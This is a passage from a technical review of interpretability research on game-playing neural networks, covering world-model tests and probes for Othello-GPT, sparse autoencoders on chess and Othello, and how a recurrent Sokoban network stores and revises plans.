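In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues developed tests that don't require access to a network's activations. They begin with a simplified Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. With 1,000 rows, a program that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states without tracking the board.

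A tiny version shows how to catch such a program. Take two columns, A and B, that hold two discs each:

| Moves so far | Discs in A and B | Legal next moves | Is "A, then A" legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | A or B | No |
| B | 0 and 1 | A or B | Yes |
| A, B | 1 and 1 | A or B | No |
| B, A | 1 and 1 | A or B | No |

The next move alone can't distinguish any of these rows. Two moves can distinguish the first two rows, because a third disc doesn't fit in column A. The last two rows have the same board, so no continuation should distinguish them.

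Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. In the compression test, two move orders lead to the same board, and the network fails if it accepts a continuation after one but not the other. In the distinction test, the boards differ, and the network should find the continuations that separate them. Let $M$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal on the first board but not on the second, and let $N$ be the set that the network accepts after the first move list but not after the second. Then

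$$\text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap N|}{|M|}$$

For "B" against "A" in the tiny game, $M$ contains AA, ABA and BAA. A program that accepts everything has an empty $N$ and a recall of 0, though it passes the compression test perfectly. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

They applied the tests to both of the original Othello networks, and also replaced some of the networks' moves with random legal ones, which they call detours:

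| | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% detours | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% detours | 5% | 97% |
| Legal games, 50% detours | 1% | 99% |

The score of 0.98 is impressive, because one bad move in any of 30 sampled continuations to the end of the game counts as a failure. The score of 0.00 is less informative than it looks. The test counts a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent. A network trained on expert games may well give weak but legal moves less than that, because experts rarely play them. If it gave such a move 1.2 per cent after one move order and 0.8 per cent after another that led to the same position, it would fail the test even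 though it had represented the board correctly both times.

The detours don't have this problem. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, about 45 per cent of 60-move games contain at least one. The network made an illegal move in 34 per cent of games, so roughly three quarters of the games with a detour later included an illegal move. The championship network evidently relies on positions looking like those that experts reach.

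It also learned from far fewer games, so the Othello results don't show whether the amount of data or its variety made the difference. Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Networks trained on 2.9 million shortest routes and on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes had similar distinction recall, 0.20 and 0.24, while a network trained on 91 million random walks scored 1.00. Having about ten times as many efficient routes raised recall only slightly, which suggests that variety matters more than amount.

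Yuan and Søgaard's error rates fit this explanation. After training from scratch on 20,000 expert games, their seven models made illegal moves 5 to 18 per cent of the time on other expert games. With 20,000 random games, the corresponding rates were 24 to 38 per cent. Expert games are easier to predict from few examples, perhaps because they keep to familiar kinds of position.

These figures also weaken one of Yuan and Søgaard's main arguments for a learned board, which is that different models had very similar internal features. They measured this similarity on the models trained on only 20,000 games. Models that make illegal moves in a quarter or more of random positions can't have learned a fully correct board and set of rules, so the features they share must include something less than that. Even the models trained on all the random games, which made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent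 of the time, made errors in 3 to 6 per cent of cases when they had to produce two moves in a row. A model with an exact board should not show such a jump in errors, and the jump is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect games that Vafa and colleagues obtained from the original network.

### Teaching the network a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask what a trained network does with a new task. If it organises games by their boards, it should find it natural to learn other facts about boards. They assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network briefly on a small set of labelled games and look at its predictions $\hat{y}$ for other games. They repeat this with many sets of labels and compute two quantities:

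$$R = P(\hat{y} = \hat{y}' \mid \text{same board}), \qquad D = 1 - P(\hat{y} = \hat{y}' \mid \text{different boards})$$

In the published scores, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. "Before" refers to a network that learned the new task without first learning Othello.

| Network | $R$ before | $R$ after | $D$ before | $D$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba (carries a running state) | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
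| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Learning Othello made the transformer no better at treating equal boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the boards the networks confuse tend to have the same legal moves. Suppose a1 is empty, b1 holds the opponent's disc and d1 holds the current player's. Then a1 is a legal move whichever player's disc is on c1, so a network that only has to predict legal moves may not need to represent the disc on c1 at that moment. When the researchers trained networks to write out the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still gave the right legal moves.

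I think this test is too harsh to settle the matter. It labels boards at random, so two boards that differ in one disc are as likely to get different labels as any other two. Even a network that recorded all 64 squares perfectly would have very similar activations for both boards and would tend to give them the same label. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, which could explain why networks confuse them. A probe can also score well on individual squares and still get many boards wrong. If it is right on 99.6 per cent of squares and its errors are independent, more than a fifth of its boards will contain a mistake.

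Networks that scored better on the random labels also did better on more natural tasks, such as predicting whether Black or White has more discs. The scores are therefore useful evidence of how readily a network can apply what it knows about the board.

### One network, two sets of rules

In ordinary Othello the same rules apply to every board, so it is hard to tell whether the network stores the board and the rules separately. Chawla and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of two games, with 20 million games of each. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same opening position and legality rule as Othello but turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Suppose b1, c1 and d1 are white, e1 is black, and Black plays a1. All three white discs turn black in Othello, but c1 stays white in NoMidFlip, so the same list of moves can produce different boards in the two games.

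The mixed network uses almost the same directions for both games, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Adding a probe direction from one game changed the network's moves in the other game nearly as well as adding the other game's own direction. This even worked for DelFlank, a variant that removes trapped discs and allows a move to any square next to one of the player's own discs. A game program could be organised the same way, with one array for the board and separate routines for the two sets of rules.

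When the two rules produce different boards, the network needs to represent the difference. The fourth-layer MLP writes a signal for squares whose contents differ under the two rules and almost none for other squares. One attention head and the MLP in the fifth layer then pass on information about which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues steered these components on move lists that fit both games, and measured how the network divided its probability between moves that only one game allows. Moves allowed only in Othello had 48 per cent of this probability before steering, 68 per cent after steering towards Othello, and 1 per cent after steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering another head in the same layer had no effect.

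So the rules to apply are partly separate from the board, but this doesn't show whether each set of rules is general or a list of cases. The DelFlank results suggest that the rules aren't fully general. A random DelFlank game rarely stays legal in Othello past move 12. When Chawla and colleagues constructed longer games that were legal in both, a probe for the DelFlank board was right on only 67 per cent of the squares, compared with 99 per cent for the Othello probe. The network can play DelFlank but doesn't keep an accurate DelFlank board where its training would almost never have required one. This is a sensible use of its capacity, since a long game that is legal in both is almost certainly Othello. A program with both sets of rules could keep both boards for as long as the moves stayed legal in both games.

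### How the network reacts to an illegal move

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, let Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. It made at least one illegal move in 11.5 per cent of the games, and about one move in 500 was illegal. Sampled moves are illegal far more often than the network's top choice, because sampling occasionally picks a move to which the network assigns a tiny probability.

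Another experiment compared, in 1,000 positions, a move that flips exactly one disc with another legal move that leaves that disc alone. The probe's log-odds score for the disc's owner differed by an average of 14 between the two moves, so the network's internal state clearly reflected whether the disc had flipped. This is good evidence that the network passes the third test, updating the variable as the program does. But the experiment covers only the simplest flips, which a list of short patterns would also get right.

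Next they inserted illegal moves into existing games: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that only the opponent could have made. A linear probe of the sixth layer told legal moves from illegal ones with 89 per cent accuracy. When it had to classify each move as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation, its accuracy was 78 per cent.

Cao and colleagues also looked for a sign of illegal moves that requires no labelled examples of them. They measured how far the activations $z_t$ move from one turn to the next:

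$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

After adjusting for the move number, they compared the lengths of the four steps starting with the suspect move with those of the four steps before it. Steps tended to become shorter after an illegal move. The measure ranked a random illegal move above a legal one 68 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent when they measured the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder. It is a weak detector because even at the best threshold it wrongly flags about a third of legal moves. The steps may also be shorter only because fewer discs changed owner, in which case the detector isn't responding to rule-breaking itself.

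Both methods had the most trouble with moves to an occupied square. This is the easiest violation for a program to detect, since it only has to check one square. But Othello-GPT's training games contained no such moves, so it was not trained to respond to them.

### Where the two readings differ

The best evidence that the network has a usable model of the game comes from unfamiliar positions. The network trained on random games keeps to the rules even when random legal moves replace about half of its own. When researchers edited its internal board into arrangements that no game can reach, it predicted the right moves for them. Memorised move sequences couldn't produce these results. The network also seems to rely on a single internal board. After Singh and colleagues erased the directions that their probe used in the sixth layer, a newly trained probe's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per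 cent, which is no better than guessing among three labels.

The evidence for shortcuts is strongest for the rules that operate on this board. The neurons check particular lines at particular squares, at least one of them updates the board under conditions that the program would reject, and damaging the network's handling of one line can leave its handling of another intact. I think the network trained on random games has a general record of the position and applies many special rules to it. These rules could fail on rare lines, such as when a move to a1 traps all six discs between a1 and h1. The program's loop handles that line like any other, but a network may have had too few examples of it to learn the rule.

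The network trained on championship games is a worse candidate for a model of the game, but its failures don't necessarily mean that it doesn't use its internal board. Li and colleagues' best probe of that network misread 9.4 per cent of squares, an average of six per board. If the internal board is that inaccurate, the network would make illegal moves even if it applied the rules perfectly.

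## Can the game state be found without knowing what to look for?

A probe can only find a variable that somebody has thought to look for. The first linear probes of Othello-GPT did badly because they looked for black and white discs, when the network had organised the board by "mine" and "theirs". The researchers at least knew from the rules of Othello that there were 64 squares to probe, but someone studying a system with unknown rules has no such list. Jonas and Kording's factorisation of transistor activity didn't need one, but it found clock signals and nothing about Space Invaders. For neural networks, the usual tool for searching without a list is now the sparse autoencoder.

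### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network can store more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction among the activations and letting the directions overlap. A single unit then responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. In the standard version, as described by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, it turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f$ and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

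$$f(x) = \max(0,\ W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constants $b$. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the mixture. Othello-GPT's residual stream has 512 numbers, while these dictionaries have 4,096 or 8,192 features, so there are many ways to rebuild the same $x$. Training chooses among them by minimising the average of

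$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the second term without changing the copy, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

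Suppose $x = (3, 4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Writing $x$ with the first two gives a penalty of $3\lambda + 4\lambda = 7\lambda$. Five times the third gives the same vector with a penalty of only $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours directions along which the activations often lie. If the network adds the same vector whenever d3 holds the current player's disc, a feature for that fact will probably lower the loss, even though the autoencoder is trained without labels for d3.

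The penalty increases with the size of each activation as well as the number of active features, so it makes the activations too small. Karvonen and colleagues address this by replacing each $f_i$ in the penalty with $f_i^{\,p}$ and lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. Doubling an activation doubles its contribution to the penalty at $p = 1$ but raises it by only 15 per cent at $p = 0.2$, so the penalty then depends mostly on how many features are active.

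### Chess and Othello as an answer key

With ordinary text, nobody knows which features a good autoencoder should find. Karvonen and colleagues used Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess network because the rules of each game supply a list of features to look for. They trained over 500 autoencoders for each game on activations from the sixth layer and compared the features with 768 statements about the chess board (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 about the Othello board (two kinds of disc on 64 squares). They used only positions where White was about to move, so "mine" always meant White's.

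A feature counts as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Suppose d3 holds my disc in 400 of 1,000 positions. Some feature is on in 200 positions, and d3 holds my disc in 190 of those. If we read the feature as "d3 holds my disc", then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{190}{200} = 0.95, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{190}{400} = 0.475, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.475}{0.95 + 0.475} \approx 0.63$$

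Coverage takes the best $F_1$ that any single feature achieves for each statement $g$, and averages over the whole list $G$:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(f_i, g)$$

If no other feature does better on d3, that statement contributes 0.63.

Board reconstruction combines features. It uses 1,000 labelled games to find every feature whose precision for a statement is at least 0.95. In 1,000 new games, it marks the statement as true whenever any of those features is on. The score is the $F_1$ of the resulting board, averaged over positions. Suppose a second feature is on in 200 other positions, and d3 holds my disc in 190 of them. Together, the two features are right in 380 of the 400 positions where either is on, and they find 380 of the 400 positions where d3 holds my disc. Precision, recall and $F_1$ for this square are then all 0.95, while coverage is still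 0.63.

| Best result | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features represent combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. When such a feature is active, the pawn is nearly always on e4, but the feature is inactive in most positions with a white pawn there. The network may treat the pair as a unit, but the sparsity penalty alone could also produce the feature. If the pawn adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations and the knight adds $(0, 1)$, two separate features incur a penalty of $2\lambda$ when both pieces are present, while a single feature in the direction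 $(1, 1)$ incurs $1.41\lambda$.

The chess scores sensibly leave out pieces on their starting squares. When Karvonen and colleagues included them, a first-layer autoencoder's reconstruction score rose from 0.01 to 0.52, because early in a game, knowing only how far into the text you are is enough to guess most of the board.

The autoencoder rows are also less impressive because they show the best of several hundred dictionaries, and the researchers needed the true board states to identify it. Older measures that don't require the board states, such as how well the network plays when the autoencoder's output replaces the original activations, couldn't distinguish the larger dictionaries from the smaller ones, although the larger ones matched the board better. The chess figures are also uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

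Karvonen and colleagues also tested chess properties other than piece locations, including pins, forks and en passant. A pinned piece can't move without exposing its king, and a fork is an attack on two valuable pieces at once. En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn has advanced two squares.

| Property ($F_1$) | Linear probe | Autoencoder reconstruction | Autoencoder reconstruction, random weights |
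|---|---|---|---|
| En passant is available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| The player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Castling and en passant rights are part of the game state but don't appear on the board. The en passant result is stronger evidence, because castling leaves an obvious mark in the text and can be detected with a score of 0.75 even from an untrained network. The low scores for pins and forks may not be due to the autoencoder, since linear probes also do poorly on them.

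### What changed after 2024

The result depends heavily on the choice of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on Othello-GPT, choosing versions with roughly equal numbers of active features (184 to 260 on average). The designs' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. A linear probe of the same layer was right on 99.4 per cent of squares, so the weaker autoencoders missed information that the layer contained. Cao and colleagues also cite an earlier report titled *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*.

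Cao and colleagues also noticed that Karvonen's evaluation software divides Othello coverage by 192 statements, including those about empty squares, but scores only 128 of them. Even a perfect dictionary would therefore score only 0.667. If this error affects the 0.52 in the table above, the corrected value is 0.78. The linear probes' 0.99 is above 0.667, so the error can't have affected it, and the two rows may not be comparable. The 2024 paper's definition divides by 128, so it is unclear how far autoencoders fall behind on this measure.

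### Naming the features of a smaller Othello network

In the thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) searched for a rule that predicts when each feature is on, rather than checking features against a list of squares. The network has six layers and was trained on 5.7 million random games on a six-by-six board. When a position has $k$ legal moves, 99.62 per cent of the network's top $k$ choices are legal on average.

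The thesis uses a different loss, the sum of the network's error in predicting the next move and the number of active features. This trains the dictionary to preserve the network's moves rather than copy its activations. Zhang trained autoencoders on the residual stream and also transcoders, which replace an MLP by computing its output from its input through a sparse dictionary. Inserting any one of these kept accuracy within 0.33 percentage points of the original. Zhang argues that features without a clear meaning must then reflect the network's own representations and not a poor copy. That doesn't quite follow, because a dictionary trained to produce the right moves could compute them differently from the network.

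Zhang fitted a decision tree to each feature, using about 700 yes-or-no questions about the game as possible splits. The table shows the percentage of features whose tree exceeded each $F_1$ threshold.

| Layer | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8 | 50 | 58.1 | 85 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 61 | 16.7 | 76 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 64 | 10.4 | 68 |
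| 4 | 15.4 | 64 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 59 | 4.1 | 58 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 43 | 1.8 | 71 |

Zhang concludes that interpretability falls in deeper layers. It clearly does at the stricter threshold, but there is no steady decline at 0.90. Still, the trees in the last layer are often so deep that a person would struggle to understand them.

The scores may also overstate how well the rules work, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions with the feature on and off. Suppose a feature is on in 1 per cent of positions, and a rule flags all of them but also flags 1 per cent of the others. Its $F_1$ would be above 0.99 on a balanced sample, but in real games the feature would be off in about half of the positions the rule flagged.

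Many of the clearest features have rules such as "nobody has played on square 16". Zhang calls them sequence trackers and treats them as a record of the game's history. But this feature could also be called "square 16 is empty", because Othello discs never leave the board and a square outside the centre is therefore empty exactly when nobody has played on it. Zhang's descriptions of the board covered black, white, own and opposing discs but had no separate entry for an empty square, so the tree could express this fact most simply as history. When Zhang set the feature to zero, the probability of playing on 16 fell by more than 90 per cent at all 14 moments when that move was legal, which is consistent with both descriptions.

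Other interventions tested whether the network uses what the rules describe. In a position where the last move was on square 32, Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer features, "the move is 32" and "the move is 18". The probability of moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7 to 0.2 per cent, and that of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05 to 14.1 per cent. Edits to the board worked less completely. Zeroing nine fifth-layer features for an opposing disc on square 8 raised the probability of a move that the disc had made illegal from 0.02 to 7.37 per cent, but the probability of moves that were legal only with the disc in place fell only from 25.7 to 21.8 per cent. All six experiments used positions from a single game, so they show that some features work as described but not how many do.

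Between 13 and 20 per cent of features had no good rule, even when Zhang replaced the single tree with a forest of 100 trees. Zhang attributes this to missing descriptions. The exact share is doubtful, because about 70 per cent of autoencoder features score above 0.90 with a single tree in this comparison, but only half do in the counts behind the table.

### An agent that has to guess the rule

In the Game of Hidden Rules, the player can't see part of the state. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to clear a board of nine objects by putting each into one of four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket accepts which shape. Triangles, for example, belong in bucket 3 under the first rule and bucket 2 under the second, and no shape has the same bucket under both. The agent sees the board, up to eight previous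 attempts, and whether the game accepted each one. A single attempt is enough to identify the rule.

In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, the agent starts by following the second rule and switches after a rejection. They trained an autoencoder on its activations with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert_2^2$$

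Here $h$ is the activation vector, $z$ is the vector of feature activations, and $\ell$ is the vector of the agent's scores for its possible actions. A linear map $G$ predicts $\ell$ from $z$. This term favours features that help to predict actions.

They then grouped the features that were each at least 80 per cent precise for a given bucket. Whenever the agent chose that bucket, at least one feature in its group was on, so recall was 1.00. But precision was only 0.51, meaning the agent had chosen that bucket about half the time when any feature in the group was on, because each feature added its own false positives. For the four shapes, recall was 0.79 and precision was 0.72.

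These results concern the agent's chosen action, which its activations must contain because the network computes the action from them. The hidden rule is more interesting, but the evidence that the agent represents it consists of examples. One feature is on when the agent opens by putting a circle in bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time. Another is on when it puts a square in bucket 2, which it does only when that move is correct. Both features combine an action with a guess about the rule. To show that the agent stores the rule itself, Tan and colleagues would need a feature that comes on after the first informative attempt and stays on regardless of which shape the agent moves next.

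### Language models trained on tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, asked what reinforcement learning changes inside a language model. They trained three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose moves in tic-tac-toe from a written description of the board. The best one chose an optimal move in 74 per cent of test positions. They trained their autoencoders on ordinary web text because they worried that training on game positions would build the game into the dictionary of features.

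They tested seven hypotheses about what organises the model's representations of the board. For each property, they mapped the rebuilt activations in two dimensions and measured how well the map's main axis separated the groups, compared with the spread within each group. They also trained linear probes on the original activations. A probe score (AUROC) of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are results from the middle of the best model:

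| Property | Separation before training | Separation after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as "must block" | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Boards that are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shared pattern in a row, column or diagonal | 11 | 39 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

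The other two hypotheses concerned whether a board is reachable in play and whether the model's move is the best one. Probes identified reachable boards perfectly before and after training. The quality of the move didn't produce clear groups.

Only the stage of the game became a dominant feature, and the model could already get that from the prompt by counting pieces. The probes found no new information about strategy or symmetry, although the model had become much better at choosing moves. Nagar and Tan conclude that training rearranged existing information rather than adding concepts. That fits the seven properties they tested, but the improvement in play may come from something they didn't test. The patterns in lines are the only property they didn't choose in advance, and emerged when an algorithm grouped the activations.

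The model's choice of move doesn't seem to depend on the middle-layer direction for whose turn it is. Pushing the activations along that direction left the answer unchanged, while random pushes of the same size disrupted it. In 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, Nagar and Tan copied activations from one board to the other at the point where the model gives its answer. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the copying. Copies at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. They conclude that the decision lies in the late layers. But they didn't copy activations at the words that describe the board, where earlier layers may hold relevant information.

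### Concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, may use ideas for which no human has a name. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. Instead of building a dictionary of everything in the activations, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it considered worse. They looked for a direction $v$ that used few units and consistently gave a higher value to the preferred line:

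$$v \cdot z^{+} > v \cdot z^{-}$$

where $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are activations from the better and the worse line. This still requires a contrast between two sets of examples, but AlphaZero supplies it and nobody has to name the concept first.

Many such directions could be accidents, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if the earlier version then agreed more often with the full AlphaZero in other positions of the same kind. To test novelty, they kept directions that they could reconstruct better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games.

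Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions, by varying amounts. Because there were so few players and none practised without the solutions, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from learning a concept and how much from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Answers were also marked correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may partly have learned to predict what AlphaZero would choose.

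### What a researcher without the rules would find

An autoencoder finds directions without labels, but Zhang, like Karvonen and colleagues, relied on the game's rules to interpret them. Someone who had Othello-GPT and its move lists but had never heard of Othello could easily name a feature that stays on until a particular move appears in the list. A feature for "d4 is theirs" would be baffling, because it would switch on and off when nobody had played on d4. To explain it, they would have to work out that pieces can be flipped. Still, the autoencoder would have found a feature worth explaining, which a probe could not have done without labels.

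When the rules of the game can be used to name features, the best dictionaries recover most of the Othello board and somewhat less of the chess board. They don't represent it with one entry per square, as a program would. They also contain features that a program implementing the rules wouldn't need, such as pairs of pieces, threats by a rook, or, in Zhang's network, a nearly full board with few legal moves left. Some of these probably reflect information the network uses to predict moves, and others may exist only because the training penalty favors combinations. Editing the features is the way to distinguish the two, but it is still unreliable. In Davis and colleagues' chess experiments, edits with autoencoder features succeeded less than half as often as edits with linear probes.

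## How does a Sokoban-playing network store and extend a plan?

Othello-GPT needs only the current position to predict legal moves, but a Sokoban player has to consider positions many moves ahead. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail how one small network does this.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push a box but not pull it, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can never move again. A box against an outer wall can only slide along that wall, which loses the level if the wall has no free target. Other fatal pushes look like progress. For example, pushing a box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor may block the way to another box further in.

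Most of the levels in this research come from Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated puzzles with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor. The player gets 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, gets 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 for every step. A player that always goes for the nearest point will sometimes fail to finish the level.

### A network with no planner built in

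MuZero chooses its moves with a search procedure that its designers wrote. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without a hand-written search procedure. They gave the network a flexible architecture and trained it with standard model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to reward and doesn't train a separate model of the game.

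Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a stack of recurrent layers whose hidden state has the same layout as the board. In the version that later studies examined, each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. DRC(D, N) has D layers and runs through all of them N times before each move, with each run called a tick. DRC(3,3) therefore performs nine layers of computation in a row for each move, and it carries its hidden state over to the next move.

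Each layer computes several intermediate grids, called gates, and combines them into its new hidden state. With minor parts left out, every gate has the form

$$g_d^n = \phi\left(W_e * e + W_1 * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_2 * h_d^{n-1} + b\right)$$

Here $*$ means sliding a small filter, or kernel, across the board, and $e$ is the encoded picture. The term $h_{d-1}^{n}$ is the hidden state of the layer below, $h_d^{n-1}$ is this layer's own hidden state one tick earlier, and $\phi$ keeps the values within fixed limits. The lowest layer receives the top layer's state from the previous tick. The kernels in $W_1$ and $W_2$ each cover a three-by-three block of squares, so information travels at most one square per layer, except through a shortcut that sends board-wide averages and maxima to every square.

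### Extra time before the first move

If the network plans during its ticks, more ticks should help. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters and made it stand still for the first few steps of each level. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give the share of levels solved with and without six such steps:

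| Network | Medium levels | Medium, six extra steps | Hard levels | Hard, six extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 76.6% | 81.3% | 42.8% | 49.7% |
| DRC(1,1) | 28.1% | 33.9% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| ResNet (no memory) | 59.4% | – | 26.2% | – |

The much weaker DRC(1,1) gained about as much on medium levels as DRC(3,3), so the size of the gain is a poor measure of how well a network plans. The levels that benefited are more informative. They tended to have longer solutions, but the benefit did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. On levels that only the delayed network solved, the undelayed one had put its first box on a target about four steps too early on average. Standing still can't have helped only by postponing a disastrous opening move, because even without a delay the first box reached a target after more than six steps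 on average.

The network also creates its own delays by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Six forced steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of forced steps, the network made the same subsequent moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

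They conclude that the network has learned to pace to gain computing time. The replacement experiment shows that pacing and waiting have much the same effect, but the cycles could also be a by-product of acting on an unfinished plan. In one simple level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps to the right, then turned round and went left. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle also did poorly, with an F1 of 0.31. The researchers point out that the ResNet almost never walks in circles, so training can remove the habit. But the ResNet has no memory and would repeat a circle forever if it returned to the same position, so training puts much stronger pressure on it to avoid circling.

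### Reading the plan off each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for the plan inside it. They reasoned that a Sokoban plan could consist of labels on each square, and they chose two kinds. One gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended.

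They trained linear probes on the hidden memory of each layer and compared them with probes of the board itself. A one-square probe receives only the numbers at the square in question, while a nine-square probe also receives those of its neighbours. These are F1 scores averaged over the five labels, for the best layer:

| What the probe receives | Agent's approach | Box push |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the network | 0.86 | 0.93 |
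| Nine squares of the network | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Nine squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Including neighbouring squares adds little when the probe reads the network, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. The comparison with the board meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that no equally simple function should get the answer from the observation. This condition is easy to meet here because a single square of the board can show a box but not where the nearest target is. A stricter test would compare the probe with a predictor that sees the whole board and draws a straight line from each box to a target.

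### How the notes change over time

The notes usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and they build up gradually. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the decoded notes predicted its later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 ticks. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several often grew at once.

Some routes also changed before the agent moved. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A longer route replaced this one within a few ticks. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target. Only one of the boxes could reach any other target, and its route then switched to a different one. When the researchers added a wall across a route mid-game, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut,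 the route changed in some levels but not in others. These are selected examples from hand-made levels, so they show that such revisions happen but not how often.

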